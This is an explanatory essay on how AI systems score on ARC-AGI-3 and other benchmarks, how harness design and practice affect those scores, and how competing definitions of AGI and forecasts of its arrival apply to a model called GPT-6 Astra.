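ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can investigate an unfamiliar world efficiently. It consists of 135 turn-based video games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved them without prior knowledge or instructions. A language model receives each frame of a game as text, with the level number, and chooses a move. The model has to explore, work out the rules, infer what counts as winning and plan how to win.

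For each level, the score compares the number of actions the agent took with the number a person took:

level score = (person's actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 100%

If a person needs 20 actions, an agent that needs 40 scores 25% and one that needs 200 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of the person's actions to the agent's penalises agents that try everything. Later levels count for more because they require a deeper understanding of the game. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how much experience an agent needs, regardless of how much computation it uses.

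ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* how Astra handled a maze game with guards and moving patrols in a separate trial where it could also write and run code. Astra wrote different programs to find routes, model combat, model the patrols, and check its predictions against what it observed in the game.

The model formed hypotheses and tested them. This is harder than writing a simulator for FLUX, the invented game with written rules, because nobody had given Astra any rules.

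Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. No leading model reached 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and a revision the next month put the highest launch score at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

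Some of this rise may come from practice at this type of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though there is no proof it did. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

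By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores are hard to compare with Astra's 62.7%, because the choice of harness can change a score by more than 30 points. Smaller models were still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, though it scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the model sees the whole puzzle at once. At least in small models, the ability to solve a puzzle may be quite different from the ability to find out what the puzzle is.

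### One model in two harnesses

The standard harness passes on only the notes the model saves during a game. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long. Astra's best score in that harness was 99.9%. The weights were the same, so better memory within a game raised the score by about 37 points.

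The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. When both harnesses used the same setting, the gap ranged from 36 to more than 80 points. The adapter was also cheaper to run at every setting. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems that the standard harness caused for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems roughly tripled Sol's score on the 25 public games and cut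 its output to a sixth.

| Model, at its maximum reasoning setting | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two rows use different games, so the comparison between models is rough. But Sol scored only 7.8% in the standard harness on the unpublished games, which suggests they are no easier than the public ones. A better loop helped both models a great deal, but Sol, the older model, still did worse with a good memory than Astra did with a poor one.

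This is strong evidence that a weak harness can hide a frozen model's abilities, but weaker evidence that a loop can give a model new ones. OpenAI already trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, so a harness that keeps the reasoning removes a handicap without making the model more capable, like letting a chess player remember her plan between moves.

Neither comparison separates the effect of keeping the reasoning from the effect of compaction. Keeping hidden reasoning seems to be only part of the explanation. With reasoning set to "none", Astra presumably had little or no hidden reasoning to keep, yet it scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it. Perhaps most of the improvement came from a better record of its moves and their results.

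A harness can also raise a score by containing the answers. The Decoder describes a test in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had designed for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a similar score, 95.3% on the public games, for a harness with as much human intelligence as possible built in. OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness with memory and tools for running code, scored just 5.2% in a May run, so memory alone evidently wasn't enough for that system.

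According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. OpenAI's two settings meet this standard. An agent could use them for editing clips as well as for solving puzzles.

The comparison can't show whether Astra learned anything that lasts. Both harnesses help the model within a single game but leave its weights unchanged, and nobody measured whether Astra needed fewer actions in its hundredth game than in its first. The games are also simpler than most jobs. ARC Prize notes that their goals are fixed and their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. In comedy, by contrast, an audience may tire of a joke it loved a few days earlier.

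### Practice that can start again

Reinforcement learning needs a way to check whether an attempt succeeded. Patel argued in June 2026 that for fast progress, developers also need to be able to run the same task thousands of times from the same starting point, a property he calls "grindability". For example, they can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of a program with a missing feature, let them all try to add it, and reward the attempts that worked.

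Nobody can rerun a Senate campaign with one speech changed to see whether that speech mattered, and the result arrives months after most of the decisions that produced it. Patel's other examples are building a company, winning court cases and trading profitably. He thinks models will struggle to improve at such things until they can learn much more from each attempt.

A standard calculation shows how many attempts it can take to tell a good approach from a mediocre one. Suppose one campaign strategy wins 50% of the time and another wins 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of trials for each strategy has to be about

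(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

or 768 in total. For a coding task that takes ten minutes, a thousand agents could do this in ten minutes. With about 17 US Senate seats up for election in an average year, campaigns would need some 45 years, by which time politics would have changed.

Many jobs fall between these extremes. If a robot takes five minutes to attempt a kitchen task, including the time for someone to put everything back, one robot needs 64 hours for 768 attempts and a hundred robots need less than an hour. That is far slower than the text simulation of household chores, but far faster than elections. The speed of feedback also varies within a single business. A shop can try two prices on hundreds of customers in a week, but it signs a lease only once every few years. Patel's argument therefore applies to particular decisions more than to whole professions.

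ARC-AGI-3 fits the argument well. Its games restart instantly and respond the same way every time, and developers can make more games like them. Models' scores rose from less than 1% to nearly 100% within six months. If the laboratories did practise on such games, Patel would expect fast progress in this kind of domain.

But ARC-AGI-3 also gives some support to the laboratories' bet that broad practice will produce a learner that gets enough from each experience to do without repetition. Lyndon Johnson, for example, didn't need a thousand campaigns to become good at politics. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models solved. Instead, once the best models understood a game's rules, they generally played it about as efficiently as people did.

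So training at scale can apparently produce a model that learns new games quickly. It is much less clear whether this skill carries over to election campaigns. In a game, the agent sees the effect of each move immediately, without other events obscuring it. In a campaign, a candidate may gain two points in the polls after a speech because of the speech, a rival's scandal or the price of petrol.

### Computer use

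Patel's main evidence was that models had improved more slowly at operating a computer than at coding. This puzzled him because software can easily check whether many computer tasks succeeded, such as placing an order. He gave several possible reasons, including a shortage of good training data that combines text with images. But he thought people underrated how hard it is to have models repeat the same task many times. A laboratory can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. It has to build copies of popular websites and programs, which takes a lot of human work.

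He also predicted that this would change once models could write accurate copies themselves. Computer use is therefore a useful test of his argument, because it could become repeatable while campaigns and court cases remain unrepeatable. If models improve quickly at computer use once the copies are available, but remain weak where no copies are possible, that would support his argument.

Three months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the computer-use test Amodei had cited. AGI Society lists this score among OpenAI's own figures. The two versions are different tests, so their scores don't form a single trend.

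It also matters whether a score counts only finished tasks or gives partial credit. Suppose a job is to book a flight, reserve a hotel, add both to a calendar and file an expense form. An agent that always does the first three correctly and gets the form wrong would score 75% with partial credit and 0% for full completion. An employer who wants the whole job done would care about the second score. We can't tell from Astra's score of 72.6% alone how close it is to working without someone checking its work.

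Games offer another sign of progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, operating a computer through Codex, beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The agent could evidently use unfamiliar software for a long sequence of decisions. But OpenAI chose to publish this one success, so it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

Neither result settles whether Patel was right about repetition. To settle it, OpenAI would have to disclose how much of the improvement came from practice in copied software and how much from better vision or general reasoning. The most informative test would use programs that no laboratory has copied. If Astra did nearly as well on an insurance company's private claims system as on OSWorld 2.0, practice on copies would have taught it skills that transfer to other programs. If its score fell sharply,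 developers might have to copy every important program separately.

### Whether agents improve or just perform well

An agent can score well after a period of work without having learned from that work, so *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends testing the agent again after resetting its memory.

*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to this. An agent running GPT-5.6 played the 25 public games, wrote manuals for them, and won all 183 levels using those manuals. Bedi then gave the manuals to a cheaper model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Agno, the software company that published the experiment, reports that Flash scored 37.33 without the manuals and 96.42 with them, and that it used a third as many tokens per game when it had them.

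Experience clearly improved the results of Flash, the cheaper model, without any change to the weights. But the manuals covered the same games Flash then played. A person who reads a walkthrough also does better at that game without getting better at games in general. A harder test would be to give Flash the manuals for 24 games and have it play the remaining one. If it did better than with no manuals, GPT-5.6's manuals would contain something about how to investigate a game as well as how to win particular ones.

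For Patel's podcast, notes on last week's clips help if next week's clips are similar. An agent that has learned how to find out what an audience wants could also help when the audience changes.

Improvement is harder to measure in a real business. The AI-managed shop in San Francisco ran for four months, long enough for the consequences of its failures to accumulate, so those failures are more informative than an error in a short test. But the total loss of $62,000 doesn't show whether the manager learned anything. If the monthly losses had been $25,000, $18,000, $12,000 and $7,000, it might have been improving, while the same losses in reverse order would have suggested that it was getting worse.

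Even if the shop's results improved steadily, the AI manager's learning might not be the cause. New shops often lose money at first, and human staff might have learned to work around the manager's mistakes. A second shop whose AI manager lost its memory every night would help to rule out these explanations, but the two shops would have different customers, and one pair would prove little. A simulated shop would allow thousands of comparisons, but they would be useful only if its customers, landlord and staff behaved enough like real ones.

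## What happens when definitions of human level are applied to one system

GPT-6 Astra plays unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, but nobody has shown that it learns a job the way an employee does. Whether it is human-level depends on the definition. Astra is a good model to try the definitions on because well-informed people disagree about whether it is AGI.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people may look back on this period, and perhaps this model, as the creation of AGI. The AGI Society quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September 2026, three days after the launch. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus objected within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

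OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't call the model AGI. ARC Prize, on whose games Astra achieved one of its most striking results, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

### Nine standards for one model

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the comparison separates tests of Astra itself from results for earlier models, from estimates, and from abilities with no comparable evidence. The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet establish that Astra is an AGI.

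Keeping the kinds of evidence apart prevents two mistakes: treating an untested ability as a missing one, and crediting Astra with another model's work. For example, within days of the executives' statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it.

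The table below combines some of the AGI Society's tests with five other standards. Two are OpenAI's and ARC Prize's definitions of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on ten mental abilities. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does. Forrester, a research company, judges AI by how well it learns, collaborates and builds tools. The verdicts in the table are not the AGI Society's.

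| Definition or test | What it requires | Evidence for Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Passing as a person in typed conversation | Results for earlier GPT models | Probably met |
| Lovelace test | Creating something the system's designers can't account for | Results for earlier GPT models | Cannot be told |
| Coffee test | Making coffee in an unfamiliar home | OpenAI's launch results include no physical tasks | Cannot be told |
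| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning new games as efficiently as people who finish them | 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on the harness | Met in one harness only |
| ARC Prize's definition of AGI | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Games with fixed rules and goals | Cannot be told |
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and outperforming people at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on a test of multi-step workflows | Probably not met |
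| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten mental abilities | No published score seems to exist; GPT-5 got 57% | Cannot be told |
| Chen and colleagues | Fluent conversation and expert-level reasoning in several fields | 96.0% on graduate-level science questions, 97.6% on very hard mathematics | Met, if test scores are enough |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Learning, collaborating and building tools under close supervision | Learns within a session, builds its own tools, collaborates unreliably | Met, according to Forrester |

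The imitation game is "probably met" based on a 2025 test of GPT-4.5, which used five-minute conversations and is described in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* A much newer model would probably do at least as well, though OpenAI trains its models to do many things besides imitate people.

People could agree on all of Astra's results and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they have different thresholds in mind. Forrester, for example, accepts learning that lasts for one session, so anyone who thinks human-level intelligence includes continual learning will reject its verdict. Huxiu argues that the disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived, since a model that had crossed the threshold would have ended the dispute. That would be true of a model that passed every test in the table, but not of one that met some definitions and failed others.

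### Work that people pay for

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides the charter's definition into breadth and autonomy. Astra has to be good at many kinds of work, and it has to do them without a person directing each step. The articles that discuss this definition rely mainly on three tests:

- On OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use test, OpenAI's table labels Astra's 72.6% a "partial score", so it includes credit for unfinished tasks.
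- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks in real software, Astra scored 59.3%, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.5% for Claude Opus 5.
- On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow, Astra scored 41.4%, more than double Sol's 18.1%.

If the last score counts completed workflows, Astra still fails nearly three in five. But the definition is about outperforming people, and OpenAI lists no human scores beside these results. The tests also don't sample tasks in proportion to their value in the economy, and they leave out plumbing and nursing. The evidence therefore suggests that Astra doesn't meet the charter's definition, but it isn't conclusive.

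Autonomy is also difficult to score because OpenAI limits it. Astra makes routine assumptions when a user doesn't answer, but waits for the user before making consequential decisions. A careful employee does the same, so how often a model stops to ask isn't a good measure of what it could do alone. In *AI is now superior to humans*, the journalist Goldstuck suggested letting Astra take the reporters' questions at its own launch as a more direct demonstration.

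### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To quantify this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly.

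The researchers chose ten abilities and gave each one 10 points, with 100 points signifying AGI. They adapted tests that psychologists use on people, and scored GPT-4 and GPT-5:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
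| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests of long-term memory storage cover much of what Patel wanted from his models. One tests personalisation adherence, which means remembering a person's rules, preferences and corrections and applying them later without a reminder. Others involve recalling the plot of a novel draft from the day before, or formatting a balance sheet to match a standard discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on all of these tests.

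That gap is GPT-5's largest, but it accounts for only 10 of the 43 missing points. By this definition, a loop that gave GPT-5 lasting memory and nothing else would raise its score from 57 to at most 67, still 33 points short of human level. To get closer, the loop would also have to improve other abilities, such as working memory or vision.

Now take two imaginary systems that are much better than GPT-5. One has full marks on nine abilities and no long-term memory, and the other is slightly imperfect at everything:

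9 × 10 + 1 × 0 = 90

10 × 9 = 90

The two systems have the same total, but working with them would be very different. The forgetful one would need the same corrections every morning. An average can hide this difference because strength in one ability offsets weakness in another, however serious. Averages are less misleading for people, because someone who is strong in one mental ability tends to be strong in others. A person with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory would be a rare patient with amnesia, and any psychologist who reported the total would also mention the amnesia.

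Hendrycks and colleagues publish the score for every component, call the pattern "jagged", and require all 100 points for AGI, so a system that scores 90 doesn't qualify. The total becomes misleading when people quote it alone or read 90 as nine tenths of the way to replacing a person.

A different formula would expose the gap. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores, as fractions of full marks, and takes the tenth root:

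(s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero would give both GPT-5 and the forgetful system 0%. But this formula is too sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5 earned just one of the ten points for storing memories, its score would jump from 0% to about 49%, though its memory would still be terrible. The weights are just as arbitrary. If memory counted for 40% of the total instead of 10%, the forgetful system's weighted average would be 60%.

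*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, reaches a similar conclusion. It says the definition has a fixed foundation that its proponents can't revise at will, but that the weights, the adaptation of the tests and the formula for the total are still discretionary. The total also depends on which abilities are counted. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues used only ten abilities from a list of sixteen, leaving out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch. If those six counted equally with the other ten and GPT-5 scored nothing on them, its total would fall from 57% to about 36%.

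That paper appeared in November 2026 and still used the scores from 2025, so newer ones may not exist. Astra would surely score higher than GPT-5, but the margin depends partly on whether notes count as memory. In Codex, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills, and can search the earlier windows. A model whose notes also lasted between sessions could use them to answer many of the memory questions. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying abilities, and they distrust tasks that a system can solve through "compensatory strategies". The memory score could approach 10 if a notes file counts as memory, but it might stay near zero if the file counts as a compensatory strategy.

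The definition also gives little weight to what made Astra famous. Working out unstated rules from feedback, which the researchers call adaptation, is worth one point, and planning is worth another. GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, so learning to play ARC-AGI-3 like a person could add at most 3 points to that score.

OpenAI's launch tables include the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages results from several tests. Astra scored 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9 and below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who looked only at the index would have missed that Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench, and would not have seen why Brockman dated the creation of AGI to Astra.

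### Which people set the standard on ARC-AGI-3

People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but this is partly because ARC Prize removed or revised the games that were too hard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who had 90-minute sessions and one attempt at each game, with no instructions. A game counted as solvable if at least two people, usually out of about ten, beat it.

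ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (about 42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while 12 of the 14 who tried another did not.

A panel can easily solve a game that most of its members can't. If each of ten people has a 42% chance and they play independently, the probability that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.58¹⁰ − 10 × 0.42 × 0.58⁹ ≈ 96%

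So the claim that "humans can solve 100% of the games" describes what a small group can do between them. OpenAI put the average person's score at 48%. That score can be higher than the 42% completion rate because players earn credit for the levels they finish even if they don't finish the game.

The same thing happened with an earlier ARC test. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks, although 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the ten or so people assigned to each.

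For efficiency, ARC Prize uses another standard, the median number of actions among the players who completed a level. Suppose ten people try a level, six give up, and four finish in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The median is 35 actions, and only two of the ten people matched or beat it. So a player who scores 100% is well above the typical person who tried the level.

The standard used to be the second-best player, who took 30 actions in this example. An agent that needed 40 actions would have scored (30 ÷ 40)², or 56%, under the old rule and (35 ÷ 40)², or 77%, under the new one. In practice, this change and a higher cap on the score for each level together raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point.

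Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, above the average person's 48% but below the 100% that the panels achieved between them. The result can therefore support either "better than most people" or "worse than people". The comparison with the average is rough because ARC Prize has released human replays only for the public games, and Astra's score comes from unpublished ones. With the adapter that preserves its reasoning, Astra passed even the finishers' standard, using fewer actions than the median finisher on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

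The verdict changes again if human level requires human cost, which Astra doesn't match, at least for these games. Its best run cost $18,817 and covered at most the 110 of 135 games that aren't public, so each game cost at least $171. People cost about $12.78 per attempt. With a 42% success rate and a $5 bonus for each win, that comes to about $35 per solved game, so Astra cost nearly five times as much, if not more. ARC Prize also calculated a human cost that counts only the electricity a player's brain uses. At 0.067 cents a game, it would make Astra about 250,000 times as expensive.

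When ARC Prize published its human results, it wrote that AGI "is here when a system can learn like a human" and presented the data as proof that this hadn't happened. After Astra closed most of the gap, ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI. This was consistent with its statement at the test's launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a person can learn, whereas the games in the test have fixed rules and clear goals.

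ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of systems that improve themselves. If the next test requires innovation that most people never achieve, failing it won't show that a system is below human level.

### The exchange in Nature

Chen and colleagues made their case in February 2026, seven months before Astra. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that "by reasonable standards" there are already artificial systems that are generally intelligent. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the evidence they use as three tiers:

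1. Adequate conversation and basic literacy, roughly what the Turing test requires.
2. Expert performance, such as a gold medal in an academic olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues think leading language models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because people are generally intelligent without it. They also argue that we judge each other's intelligence by a growing body of evidence rather than by one decisive test.

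In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject three premises of this argument.

They deny that success on benchmarks is good evidence of general ability. Developers train models on the tests or on similar material, so a model can do well and then fail when conditions change slightly. In one set of medical studies, models still answered correctly after researchers removed information the answers should have depended on, but became unreliable when the cases changed slightly. This is a strong objection to using the olympiads and exams in the second tier as evidence. It is weaker against ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unpublished games with unfamiliar rules, though developers could have trained models on similar games.

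Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But that gain depends on how fast companies adopt AI as well as on what it can do, and the forecast predates the models Chen and colleagues were discussing.

They also deny that behaviour is enough to establish intelligence. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs of people, including photographs they've never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason as humans do. In a study of news sources, language models often gave the same reliability ratings as people but used different criteria. The models were also confident when people held back because there was little evidence.

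That last difference is in behaviour, however, so a better test could measure it. If every difference in behaviour disappeared, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would still want to know how the model reached its answers and Chen and colleagues would see little reason to ask, so no test result can settle that part of the dispute.

The remaining premise, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, is that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of situations, including new ones, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened that meaning. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. But that definition considers only what the agent achieves and not how, so it fits poorly with their objection to judging by behaviour.

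*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post by another critic, objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while early language models were general but barely articulate, and in his view they already counted as AGI. If he is right about what "AGI" means, Chen and colleagues are right too, but an employer can no longer tell from their conclusion whether the system can do a person's job.

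### AGI as a contract term

For a few months, an expert panel might have had to give a binding answer on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would take effect only if the panel agreed, and the companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes another term, which gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

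OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to want an early verdict, while Microsoft had a reason to want a late one. Having an independent panel decide was a sensible way to keep either company from controlling the verdict. On 27 February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the arrangement two months later. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the agreement of 27 April eliminated the AGI clause and gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Directions on Microsoft (2026) adds that OpenAI will make capped revenue-share payments through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". When Astra came out in September, no panel had to decide whether it was AGI, and Brockman could say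 "we're there" without changing either company's obligations to the other.

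## How soon: the forecasts and what they measure

Brockman and Marcus could disagree about whether the same model is AGI, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive means little without a definition. Forecasts of when AI will be able to learn on the job are easier to compare, because two of the forecasters were arguing with each other about the same ability.

### Learning on the job by 2026, 2028 or 2032

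In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to fit such learning into existing models, but he thought seven years was a long time, since GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier.

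Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied with even odds by the end of 2028. The two men agreed on much of what would happen before then. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including emailing people for missing invoices. Kokotajlo expected AI to surpass human programmers in early 2028, which he thought was roughly the same milestone as Patel's.

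They differ on what happens next. Kokotajlo expects AI programmers, and later AI researchers, to speed up the search for better algorithms. An innovation that might be expected in 2032 could then arrive within months.

His date requires a large speed-up. Suppose Patel is right that the problem needs seven years of work at the 2025 pace, counted from June 2025. If the pace doesn't change until January 2028, 4.5 years of work would remain, and AI would have to do that work in one year.

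In December 2025, Patel called this route "super implausible". People have been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he doubted that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would find it. He also thought the laboratories' spending on training models to make consultants' slides showed that they didn't believe in this route, since a model doesn't need that skill to automate AI research.

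The first objection is weaker than it sounds. An AI that learns inefficiently can still discover a more efficient way to learn, and running thousands of experiments might make up for learning little from each. In his reply to Patel's essay, Greenblatt expected full automation of AI research to come before AI matched the best humans at learning from few examples. He thought developers would get around the weakness by building many practice environments, using a lot of computation to learn from scarce feedback, and sharing what one copy learns with all the others.

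Testing is a more serious obstacle for Kokotajlo. To find out whether an AI editor is still improving after six months, someone has to wait six months or build a convincing simulation of the job. Without a simulation, only two such tests can be run in sequence in a year, however fast the AI researchers write code.

Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* describes gradual steps rather than one sudden breakthrough. Developers first fine-tune a model every week, and later every day, on new data that increasingly comes from real work. A more elegant method replaces this in mid-2027. Cursor already retrains Composer more than once a day.

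Douglas, of Anthropic, made the boldest forecast, predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. He can claim to have been right if notes that carry over between sessions count as a solution. But by December 2026 no public result showed a deployed system learning a job over six months as an employee does. Google's October method and Internalizer both fall well short of that.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, described a stricter standard to Transformer. A system with human-level learning would collect its own training data from its experience, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories. By that standard, Douglas's forecast has failed, unless Anthropic has an unreleased solution.

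Patel's forecast was more modest. In December 2025 he expected laboratories to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, and human-level learning to take another five to ten years, or until 2031 to 2036. That may no longer be his view. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists him among the people who revised their expectations in November 2026 after a report of faster progress at Anthropic.

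### General forecasts

The best-known forecasts of human-level AI come from four kinds of source. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, publishes a mathematical model and the views of a few specialists.

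*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's latest forecast, which uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather do without all its human researchers than without AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually every task and can automate all white-collar work.

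| Forecast | Date and sample | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | 2023, 2,778 AI researchers | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026, expert panel | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
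| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same survey | Same definition | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters | One system passes a fixed set of tests on a computer | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters | One system passes harder tests, including one in robotics | October 2032 |
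| Lifland and colleagues, AI researcher | November 2026, the group's own forecasters | A company would prefer automated researchers to the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, all white-collar work | Same forecasters | AI beats top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The forecast dates run from 2027 to 2116, but no two groups answered the same question. They also answered at different times, with the AI Impacts respondents answering in 2023, before any of the models in this dispute existed.

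AI Impacts' two questions, one about tasks and one about occupations, show how much the wording matters. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that the median forecasts are 69 years apart. They explain the gap by saying that full automation of labour also requires companies to adopt the machines. But in both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents probably imagined something different when they read "occupation", perhaps a surgeon or a teacher instead of a list of duties.

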